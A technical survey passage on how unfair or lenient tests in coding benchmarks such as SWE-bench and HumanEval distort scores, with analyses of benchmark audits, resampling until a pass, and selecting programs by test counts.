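Another remedy is to write tests that check only behaviour. AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), an account of a conference talk about the coding benchmark of that name, illustrates this with a function that must run another function supplied by the user. One test supplies a function that finishes at once, and a second supplies one that takes a few milliseconds. Both then check that the supplied function ran to the end, so a programmer can organise the internal code in any way and still pass.

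*SWE-ABS* similarly tried to keep its extra tests free of behaviour specific to the developers' patch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating generated tests, instead dropped tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation, after a language model compared those tests with the task description and reference patch. This filter and a second one for difficulty left 619 of 1,144 tasks.

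### Tests of features outside the task

Developers often fix several problems in one patch. SymPy has a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. A user reported that it sometimes left out the root 0. The developers' patch fixed that and two other problems, including missing support for composite moduli. The SWE-bench Verified task describes only the missing root, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

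It can be hard to say what a task requires. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) mention an issue that reports a failure with negative hours, but the tests also try negative minutes. They counted the task as faulty because they wanted an upper estimate of the number of bad tasks. Many programmers would say that a good fix should handle minutes too, in which case a patch that handles only hours is a true failure.

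### Flaky tests, time limits and broken set-ups

The failures described so far happen on every run, but others depend on chance or on the machine. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite had test suites that gave inconsistent results for the same candidate. The tests sometimes failed even the developers' own fix.

Two of the tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The developers' fix sorts the items, so its output is always the same. Some generated patches don't sort them and pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order. Rerunning the tests reveals that the result varies, but someone still has to decide whether the task requires a fixed order. If it does, the runs that pass are false passes. Otherwise, the runs that fail are false failures.

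Time limits also reject correct programs. A limit that is generous on a contest site's machines can be too short on a slower or busier computer. In contests, speed is part of the task, so a program with too slow an algorithm should fail. But MBPP tasks set no speed requirement, so the timeouts in Zhang's audit do not prove that those programs were wrong.

Tests for large projects need particular versions of other software, and sometimes an internet connection, to run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks when it tested GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Excluding such tasks avoids false failures, but published scores then do not always cover the same tasks.

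Even when the tests run properly, the grading software can misread the result and record a pass as a failure, or the reverse. UTBoost, a project described by Wu and colleagues, corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. That correction alone changed the verdicts on 64 patches for SWE-bench Lite and 79 for SWE-bench Verified, two benchmarks that share some tasks.

### How many tasks have unfair tests?

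The first large audit led to SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions.

These figures are high partly because a single serious objection was enough to flag a task. If reviewers had objected independently, each would have needed to object to only 27% of the tasks for 61% to be flagged. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict. Still, many of the discarded tasks seem to have been unfair. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. If the reviewers had just removed hard tasks, scores within each level of difficulty should have stayed about the same.

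Some unfair tasks remained after the filtering. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in 2025 had solved. They inspected 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, they would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, at the same rate, would raise the figure to 10%. Their final estimate was that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is invalid.

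OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found more. It covered 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention.
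- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI did not choose may contain further faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

Even 16% is well above Epoch AI's range. OpenAI examined different tasks and found faults in a larger share of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since 14 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%. Brand and Denain also extrapolated only to tasks that few or no submissions had solved, so their estimate could miss unfair tasks that several models passed, perhaps because the models reproduced the original patch from their training data. OpenAI used more reviewers per task and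 a larger sample, but it has an interest in the result because its own models lose points on unfair tasks.

After this audit OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. An automatic filter checked the descriptions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

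Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be too low. They could also be too high, because the engineers knew that the filter had flagged every task they reviewed. The engineers were supposed to form their own opinion before reading the filter's analysis, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

"Broken" also includes tests that are too lenient. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, and the engineers judged leniency the main fault in 9.4%. Subtracting these leaves roughly 23% and 25%, so the two reviews found similar shares of tasks that are unfair to correct programs and differed mostly on leniency.

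Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, but the engineers judged only 65.9% of its tasks sound. By that count, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark, through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

### Strict or lenient?

The day after OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, an independent reviewer published a smaller audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, made with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Unlike the larger audit, it found that the most common fault in the tests was leniency. In one task, for example, users had to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

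OpenAI's task selection may explain some of the difference. Its filter used records of failed attempts, among other evidence. Tests that are too strict produce many such records, while lenient tests produce passes, which raise less suspicion. A random sample does not have this bias, but the independent audit covered far fewer tasks and did not have five engineers examine each one.

Both audits count faulty tasks, whereas Datacurve, a startup that sells training data for coding models, counted wrong verdicts on individual patches. The news site VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the task. By this measure, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches in 8.5% of cases and rejected correct ones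 in 24%. Datacurve's website rounds these figures to 8% and 25%.

The 8.5% and 24% figures are almost certainly shares of all attempts, not the false-pass rate β and the false-failure rate 1 − α. VentureBeat also reports that 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which is about the sum of the two. If 8.5% were a share of the wrong patches and 24% a share of the correct ones, the total would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%.

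The rates within each group must therefore be higher. At least 8.5% of the patches were wrong, so at most 91.5% were correct, and the false-failure rate was at least 24/91.5, or 26%. Similarly, at least 24% were correct, so at most 76% were wrong, and β was at least 8.5/76, or 11%. The exact values depend on how many patches were correct. If two thirds were, the false-failure rate was 36% and β was about 25%.

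These numbers have three weaknesses. First, they depend on the judge being right. AI Engineer notes that Datacurve's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is not the same as an error rate. If the judge overlooked a bug that the tests caught, the audit counted a correct rejection as a false failure. Second, the audit covered only 30 tasks, and an unfair test usually rejects many attempts at the same task. If each task's tests wrongly rejected either all of its attempts or none, the measured 24% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 42%. Third, Datacurve publishes DeepSWE, a competitor to SWE-bench Pro, and reported wrong-verdict rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE using the same judge.

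Datacurve's result can be right even if lenient tests are more common than overly strict ones. A lenient test passes an incorrect program only when the program contains a mistake that the test misses, so it causes few false passes if most models implement the untested feature correctly. But a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention rejects every correct patch that lacks that name. Strict tests can therefore cause many more false failures than the same number of lenient tests cause false passes, especially when most candidates are correct.

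## Does generating more candidates help when the tests are imperfect?

Generating more candidates can greatly increase the share of tasks for which at least one passes the tests. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. But they counted a task as solved if any of its patches passed the benchmark's tests, even if that patch was wrong, so the results don't measure how often a user would have received a correct patch.

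The simplest way to use many attempts is to generate candidates one at a time, run the whole test suite on each, and return the first that passes.

### Drawing until a pass on one task

Let r again be the share of correct programs among the model's candidates for the task. Each draw ends the search with a correct program with probability rα and with an incorrect one with probability (1 − r)β. The chance that a draw passes at all is therefore

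s = rα + (1 − r)β.

If the candidate fails, the system draws again under the same conditions. It reaches draw k only if the first k − 1 candidates fail, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). The chance that the search ends at draw k with a correct program is then (1 − s)^(k−1) · rα. Adding these chances over the first N draws gives

P(correct program within N draws) = (rα / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision of a pass, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. Increasing N raises only the second, because a program that passes on the hundredth draw is just as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first.

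Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this formula and shows that it also applies to best-of-n selection when the system picks at random among the passing candidates, because this is the same as shuffling the n candidates and taking the first that passes. The formula assumes independent draws, which is reasonable when the model gets the same prompt each time. It no longer applies if the system shows the model its earlier failures.

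The expected number of draws, E, follows from a short argument. The first draw always takes place, and with probability 1 − s it fails and leaves the system where it started. So E = 1 + (1 − s)E, which gives

E = 1/s = 1/(rα + (1 − r)β).

With the suite from the earlier example (α = 0.95, β = 0.20) and a task on which 5% of candidates are correct, the system needs 4.2 draws on average, and 20% of the programs it returns are correct. With a perfect suite, it would need 20 draws on average. The system finishes sooner with the imperfect suite because it usually stops at a wrong program.

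With ten draws, the chance that at least one candidate is correct is 40%, but the chance that the system returns a correct one is only 19%. With 50 draws, the first figure rises to 92%, while the second levels off at 20%. The second figure cannot exceed the precision, which is the share of passing programs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one, however many programs it draws, if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's passing programs are.

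The ceiling matters little when β is tiny and there are few draws. Iyengar proves that, over N draws, false passes lower the success rate by at most N times β, compared with a suite that has the same α and no false passes. With β at 0.1% and ten draws, the loss is at most one percentage point.

Extra draws can also raise the precision if they let the system use a stricter suite. In the example, the second, independent suite would raise the precision from 20% to 54% and the average number of draws from 4.2 to 12. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse this trade-off for checkers that score each answer, where a higher threshold means more draws per accepted answer. They prove that accuracy at the strictest settings generally can't be predicted from results at low thresholds. On one grade-school maths question, two checkers gave similar accuracy with few draws, but with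 more draws one improved far more than the other.

### Why precision falls across many tasks

A system usually works on many tasks, some easy for the model and some hard. Easy tasks tend to get a passing program within a draw or two, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, on which a larger share of the passing programs is wrong. Precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, therefore falls from draw to draw across the whole set, even though it stays constant on each task.

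Stroebl and colleagues describe this with two types of task, easy and hard. In the values given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

Out of 1,000 tasks, 580 are easy and 420 hard. On the first draw, a correct program passes on about 505 easy tasks and 55 hard ones, and a wrong program passes on 19 easy tasks and 91 hard ones. So 559 of 669 passing programs are correct, or 84%. That leaves 57 easy tasks and 274 hard ones without a passing program. On the second draw, about 85 correct programs and 61 wrong ones pass, so only 58% of the passing programs are correct.

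| Draw | Hard tasks among those still open | Precision of a pass at this draw | Tasks with a correct program so far | Tasks with a wrong program so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 67.2% | 21.1% |
| 4 | over 99% | 38% | 68.8% | 23.6% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 37% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Drawing more programs still adds correct ones, so a score that counts only correct programs never falls. But from the third draw onwards, each draw adds more wrong programs than correct ones.

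Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one, and human experts judged a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found errors in 28% of the solutions that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. These false passes include right answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning, so the percentages don't apply to code.

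### When to stop drawing

Whether later draws are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a false pass is worth −c, and returning nothing is worth 0. Another draw is worthwhile only if its chance of yielding a correct program that passes is more than c times its chance of yielding a false pass, which means the precision at that draw must exceed c/(1 + c).

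With the published values, a correct pass is 5.07 times as likely as a false pass on the first draw. The ratio falls to 1.38 on the second draw, 0.72 on the third and 0.62 on the fourth, and then approaches 0.60. Because the ratio keeps falling, the system should stop before the first draw with no expected net benefit.

| Cost of a false pass (c) | Precision needed | Best number of draws | Average reward per task at the best number | Average reward with no limit |
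|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | −2.12 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 33% | no limit | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Generating too many candidates does little harm when the penalty for a false pass is about equal to the value of a correct program, but with a penalty of 4 it turns a small gain into a substantial loss. These figures ignore the computation each candidate requires, and including it would only lower the best number of candidates.

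Equation 5 in the appendix by Stroebl and colleagues, which gives the expected value of draw k, appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies the value of the draw by the chance that the search gets that far. That chance should be calculated using the original shares of the two types of task, 58% and 42%. The equation instead uses their shares among the tasks still open after k − 1 failures, which counts the failures twice. The chance comes out as 0.56 instead of 0.33 for the second draw, and 0.41 instead of 0.18 for the third. This exaggerates the later gains and losses but doesn't change their signs, because the multiplier is positive either way, so the best stopping point stays the same.

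### The 2024 experiments

Stroebl and colleagues also measured these effects on real programs, using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to select programs and the extended suites to grade them. For HumanEval, they collected at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing program. For MBPP, they collected 50 per task.

The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This relationship was nearly linear on both benchmarks and held across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy no matter how many candidates they generated.

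The effect came largely from tasks with weak tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, and the link with model strength was more pronounced on those tasks. The two-type model doesn't capture this difference because it uses the same false-pass rate for every task. On a task whose tests catch every mistake the LLM makes, a system can keep drawing candidates without losing precision.

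To find the best number of draws, Stroebl and colleagues put the 200 programs for each HumanEval task in random order, recorded the reward for every possible limit on draws, and repeated this 1,000 times. With a penalty of 4 for a false pass, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Results at lower penalties varied more. The share of false passes rose steeply with further draws for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best limits were much higher. They found no explanation for the difference.

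Their main finding, that the best number of draws is often below 10, therefore depends on assigning a penalty to wrong programs. They tried penalties from 0 to 8 but had no evidence about which of these is realistic. False passes also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct programs did, so they would probably be harder to maintain.

### Later evidence

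Iyengar reanalysed the published HumanEval data for 17 models and seemingly found the opposite. The false-pass rate β rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.97 for these models and 0.95 for ten models on MBPP.

The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measured β, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every correct program passes. With the two false-pass rates above, 88% of the weak model's passing programs and 97% of the strong model's would be correct. Tests catch a smaller share of the strong model's mistakes, but it makes so few that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

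β does not always rise with model strength. More wrong programs passed from the weaker of the two models in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*. But Iyengar's 17 models are stronger evidence than a single pair, and studies of language models that judge answers by reading them found a similar pattern. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker at checking than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three spotted Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily. A plausible reason for the pattern in code is that strong models rarely fail on ordinary inputs, and their remaining mistakes involve unusual inputs that small test suites omit.

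In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) present the most direct challenge to the pessimistic view of weak models. They gave small models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family eight attempts per task and the largest model one. Their system kept the candidates that passed a visible set of tests and returned the one the model had given the highest average probability per token. If none passed, it chose from all the candidates in the same way. Hidden tests then graded the result.

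| Benchmark | 3B model, eight attempts | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench (tasks using software libraries) | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The 7B model matched or beat a model more than four times its size, and on the researchers' data-centre hardware it was also faster. This doesn't refute the argument about ceilings, which concerns a sufficiently strong competitor, because the 32B model's first-attempt accuracy was evidently low enough for the 7B model to match. A compressed version of the 7B model reached 79.9% on MBPP+ after 50 attempts, so a competitor that got 85% right at the first attempt would probably have stayed ahead. The comparison also didn't penalise wrong programs, and the system always returned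 a program.

The gains flattened early, as the formula predicts. On MBPP+, four attempts gave the 7B model 83% of the improvement it got from 50, and eight gave it 93%. Galanti and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model. Its accuracy on HumanEval+ rose from 89.3% with one attempt to 93.9% with 50, although 98.2% of tasks then had at least one correct candidate. On MBPP+, its accuracy rose from 77.2% to 83.6%, although 88.6% of tasks had a correct candidate. On LiveCodeBench, the system returned a correct program whenever the model had written one.

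Generating more candidates also kept helping in Iyengar's experiments on CodeContests, where programs were checked against the example tests in the problem statements. On most problems, these tests accepted no wrong programs. With Llama 3 and Gemma models, a budget 64 times as large raised the share of problems with a correct answer from 2.9% to 15.3%. Stopping at the first pass gave almost the same success rates as using the whole budget and saved 5% to 25% of it, since more candidates don't raise the chance of success once one has passed. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

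### Do false failures matter less?

Stroebl and colleagues consider false failures the smaller problem, because a system that rejects a correct program can keep sampling until another correct one passes. They say that a suite might reject every correct program, but that it is unclear whether this happens in practice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark where coding agents revive old software, likewise states that false failures deny a model credit, while false passes limit what resampling can achieve. Yet of the 28 defects the benchmark's developers found in their own checks, 24 caused false failures and only 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model.

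The 2024 experiments could not test the claim because Stroebl and colleagues left out 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Such a program is a false failure by their standard of correctness, so their choice of tasks made α equal 1. They report that including these tasks made no significant difference, which suggests that false failures were too few on these benchmarks to matter.

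If a suite has no false passes, drawing more candidates makes up for false failures. The expected number of draws is 1/(rα), where r is the share of candidates that are correct and α is the probability that a correct one passes, so halving α doubles the work but every returned program is still correct. If wrong programs pass with probability β > 0, each rejected correct program gives the next wrong one a chance to be accepted. For a given r, precision (the share of returned programs that are correct) depends only on the ratio α/β, so halving α lowers it exactly as much as doubling β. When r is 30% and β is 0.20, a fall in α from 0.95 to 0.475 reduces precision from 67% to 50%.

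False passes usually do more harm than false failures because their rate varies over a much wider range. If a suite rejects one correct program in ten, α is 0.9, and the ratio α/β is only 10% lower than if the suite rejected none. Raising β, the false-pass rate, from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio to a tenth.

Replacing a rejected candidate requires a budget for further attempts. Iyengar examined patches for SWE-bench Verified that a language model had scored for correctness. With one attempt per task, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second patch to replace a correct one that the filter had rejected. Iyengar's planning method, which picks a threshold from a small labelled sample, chose no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With two or more attempts, returning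 the highest-scoring patch did better than any of the thresholds. Zhou and colleagues found that language models recognise correct answers less often on hard problems. If test suites also reject correct programs more often on hard problems, false failures are most common where correct candidates are already scarce.

The argument fails when α is zero, because only wrong programs can then pass and drawing more candidates can only find more of them. The audits of SWE-bench Pro show that such tasks exist. For example, the copied Flipt tests require an operator to return the wrong result, so any program that passes them must contain the bug.

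Suppose a strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time, but the test suite rejects every correct program and passes 20% of the wrong ones. Each draw then has a 2% chance of passing, and any program that passes is wrong. The chance that the system returns a wrong program is 18% within ten draws and 64% within 50, compared with 10% if it returned the first program without testing it.

A system that returns a random candidate when none passes does better on this task, but its accuracy falls as it draws more candidates. It is right 90% of the time with one draw, 83% with five, and 33% with 50. This drop doesn't depend on any assumption about how harmful a wrong program is.

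Even a small number of such tasks makes a late pass less likely to be correct. Take the two-type model again and assume that the tests for one easy task in ten, or 5.8% of all tasks, reject every correct program. On the first draw, precision falls only from 84% to 82%. But these tasks stay open while others drop out, so their share of the remaining tasks grows. By the tenth draw, precision is 26% instead of 37%, and by the twentieth it is below 2%. Only about 3% of tasks are still open by then, so the overall success rate falls only modestly. The best stopping point changes more. With a penalty of 0.5 for a false pass, there is no limit on the number of draws in the original model, but with these faulty tests the system should stop after six.

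## How do errors in single tests change the order of the candidates?

When a candidate has to pass the whole suite, one wrong test rejects every correct program. If each of 20 tests has a 10% chance of specifying the wrong output, independently of the others, all 20 are right for only 12% of tasks (0.9^20). For the remaining 88%, every correct program fails at least one test, so any program that passes all 20 must be wrong.

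A single verdict per program also discards most of the information in the test results. A correct program that fails two incorrect tests gets the same verdict as a program that crashes on every input. The pass matrix keeps each result separate, so a selection rule can tolerate some failures.

### Pass all, pass enough or pass the most

A threshold rule accepts any candidate that passes at least a set number of tests. With the 20 tests above, lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 raises the true-pass rate α, the share of correct programs accepted, from 12% to 96%. But it also lets more wrong programs through: if a wrong program passes each test with probability 0.6, the false-pass rate β rises from about 0.004% to about 5%. The best threshold depends on how many tests are wrong, which varies from task to task and which nobody knows in advance.

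MaxPass needs no threshold because it compares the candidates with one another. If every candidate fails a wrong test, each loses one pass and the order stays the same. A wrong test can harm the ranking only when some wrong program passes it.

Some papers call this rule majority voting. In one of them, *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), one model wrote 200 programs per task and another wrote 100 tests. Selection by MaxPass improved there as the number of tests grew.

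### A matrix that misleads MaxPass

*B⁴* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example where programs must return the sum of two numbers. Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and tests 4 and 5 expect wrong answers.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Program 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
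| Program 3 (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Program 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| α (share of correct programs that pass) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| β (share of wrong programs that pass) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| δ = α − β | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | mean 0 |

No program passes every test, so a rule that requires a perfect score returns nothing. A threshold of three passes leaves programs 1, 2 and 3, and a random choice among them is right two times out of three. MaxPass picks program 3, which is wrong, because it passes four tests while programs 1 and 2 pass three each.

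In the table, α and β describe a single test instead of the whole suite. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, call the difference δ = α − β the test's discriminative power. A test is informative if δ is positive, meaning that correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones (tests 1 and 2). It is uninformative if δ is zero (test 3) and misleading if δ is negative (tests 4 and 5).

The sum of δ over all tests is the correct programs' average lead over the wrong ones, in passes. Here the sum is zero because both groups average three passes, but the correct programs score higher than program 4 and lower than program 3. MaxPass returns only the top candidate, so it fails if even one wrong program outscores the correct ones.

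### Wrong tests that help and correct tests that don't

Test 3 is correct but doesn't help choose among the programs, because every program passes it. Fifty more tests like it would raise the scores to 54, 53, 53 and 52 and leave program 3 in front.

A wrong test can be useful if it rejects only some of the correct programs. Suppose a task doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, and a test expects an empty list back. Two of three correct programs return one and the third raises an error, while four of five wrong programs crash. Then α is 0.67, β is 0.20 and δ is 0.47. The test unfairly rejects one correct program, but correct programs still pass it more often than wrong ones.

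Sun and colleagues constructed an example with three correct programs, five wrong ones and ten tests. One test passes exactly the correct programs, and two misleading tests pass exactly the wrong ones. With only these three tests, each correct program would have one pass and each wrong program two. The other seven tests each reject at least one correct program, yet all seven have a positive δ. With all ten tests, a correct program comes first with six passes, and no wrong program has more than four. The seven flawed tests help because the misleading ones are still in the suite. If a perfect filter removed all nine flawed tests, the remaining test would separate the correct programs from the wrong ones on its own.

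In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a wrong test can never improve the ranking. They assume that all correct programs behave identically, so a test that rejects one rejects them all, which makes α zero and δ zero or negative. This assumption is reasonable for a contest problem with one right answer per input, but less so for tasks that leave some behaviour open. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a model to write tests, also gives a test a positive reward only if every correct program passes it, so it never rewards a flawed test that would improve the ranking.

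Sun and colleagues measured how often tests help, using about 200 programs and 500 tests per task, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They took tasks with both correct and wrong candidates, dropped the tests that all candidates passed or all failed, and compared each correct program with each wrong one on each remaining test.

| Benchmark | Only the correct program passes | Both pass or both fail | Only the wrong program passes |
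|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 22.6% | 72.2% | 5.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 20.7% | 74.9% | 4.4% |
| MBPP | 30.7% | 59.1% | 10.2% |

Most test results therefore have no effect on the order of a given pair. Misleading results are a minority, but on MBPP, the tests with δ near −0.9 alone lowered the accuracy of MaxPass by 5.6 percentage points.

### How large a lead is enough?

MaxPass works if the correct programs' average lead is large compared with the random variation in individual test results. When one correct program is compared with one wrong program, a test adds 1 to the correct program's lead if only the correct program passes, subtracts 1 if only the wrong one passes, and otherwise adds nothing. Over m tests, the expected lead is mδ̄, where δ̄ is the average δ across the tests.

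If the tests' contributions are independent and δ̄ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such a sum strays from its mean, gives

P(the wrong program ties or leads) ≤ e^(−m·δ̄²/2).

With w wrong candidates, the chance that at least one of them catches up is at most w times as large. This gives the bound that Sun and colleagues prove for tests with equal weight:

P(MaxPass selects a correct program) ≥ 1 − w · e^(−m·δ̄²/2).

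With 100 wrong candidates, a system needs about 380 tests to guarantee a correct choice 95% of the time if δ̄ is 0.2, but only about 95 if δ̄ is 0.4. Doubling the average quality of the tests therefore has the same effect as quadrupling their number. The number of wrong candidates matters less. With 1,000 of them and δ̄ at 0.2, about 115 more tests would restore the guarantee.

If δ̄ is zero or negative, there is no guarantee, and when it is negative, adding tests of the same quality makes the wrong order more certain. δ̄ met the paper's condition on 83% of the HumanEval tasks and 71% of the MBPP tasks that had both correct and wrong candidates. The remaining tasks are one likely reason MaxPass stopped improving after 50 to 100 tests, although 500 were available.

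The bound treats all wrong programs as equally likely to pass a given test. But 99 candidates may fail almost every test while one fails only on a rare input. The average δ̄ is then high, but MaxPass can barely distinguish that one program from a correct one.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, avoid this problem by basing a similar bound on the wrong candidate that is hardest to catch. The bound applies if the tests expose that candidate more often than they wrongly reject the correct solution, and the guarantee improves as the gap between these two rates grows.

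Both bounds are very conservative. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues chose among 32 candidates with 32 tests, a setting in which their formula guarantees nothing unless the gap exceeds 46 percentage points. Yet a trained 7-billion-parameter model improved its accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 37.0% to 48.8% by selecting programs with its own tests. The formulas are more useful for showing how test quality, the number of tests and the number of candidates trade off than for predicting accuracy.

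### More candidates bring more rivals

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the accuracy of MaxPass approaches 100% as the number of correct tests grows, provided that wrong programs sometimes fail those tests. They also prove, under the same assumptions, that its accuracy approaches zero if the number of wrong candidates grows while the tests stay the same.

Accuracy falls because each additional wrong candidate could get a high score by luck. Extra correct candidates don't compensate for this, because in the model they all pass the same tests and so have the same score.

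The default values in their simulations, based on programs and tests by the early code model CodeGen, show how strong the effect can be. On average, 9 of the 30 tests are correct and 21 are wrong. A correct program passes exactly the 9 correct tests. A wrong program passes each correct test with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.1, so it passes 9 × 0.4 + 21 × 0.1 = 5.7 tests on average. The variance is 9 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 21 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.05, so the standard deviation is about 2.

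A wrong program needs 9 passes to tie with a correct one, which is 3.3 passes, or 1.64 standard deviations, above its average. By the normal approximation, it ties or does better about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 8 wrong programs ties or does better is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. With 100 wrong programs, the chance is over 99%. The table shows what happens with more tests of the same quality.

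| Correct tests | Wrong tests | One given wrong program ties or leads | At least one of 8 does | At least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 5% | 34% | 99% |
| 18 | 42 | 1% | 8% | 64% |
| 36 | 84 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 5% |

The approximation is somewhat optimistic for so few tests because it ignores that passes come in whole numbers. The exact chance in the top row is 8.6% instead of 5%, which raises the chance for 8 wrong programs to 51%.

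These percentages count a tie as an error. If MaxPass breaks ties at random, it returns a correct program about 66% of the time when there are 2 correct candidates and 8 wrong ones, compared with 20% for a random choice. With 25 correct candidates and 100 wrong ones, a random choice is still right 20% of the time, but MaxPass less than 3%.

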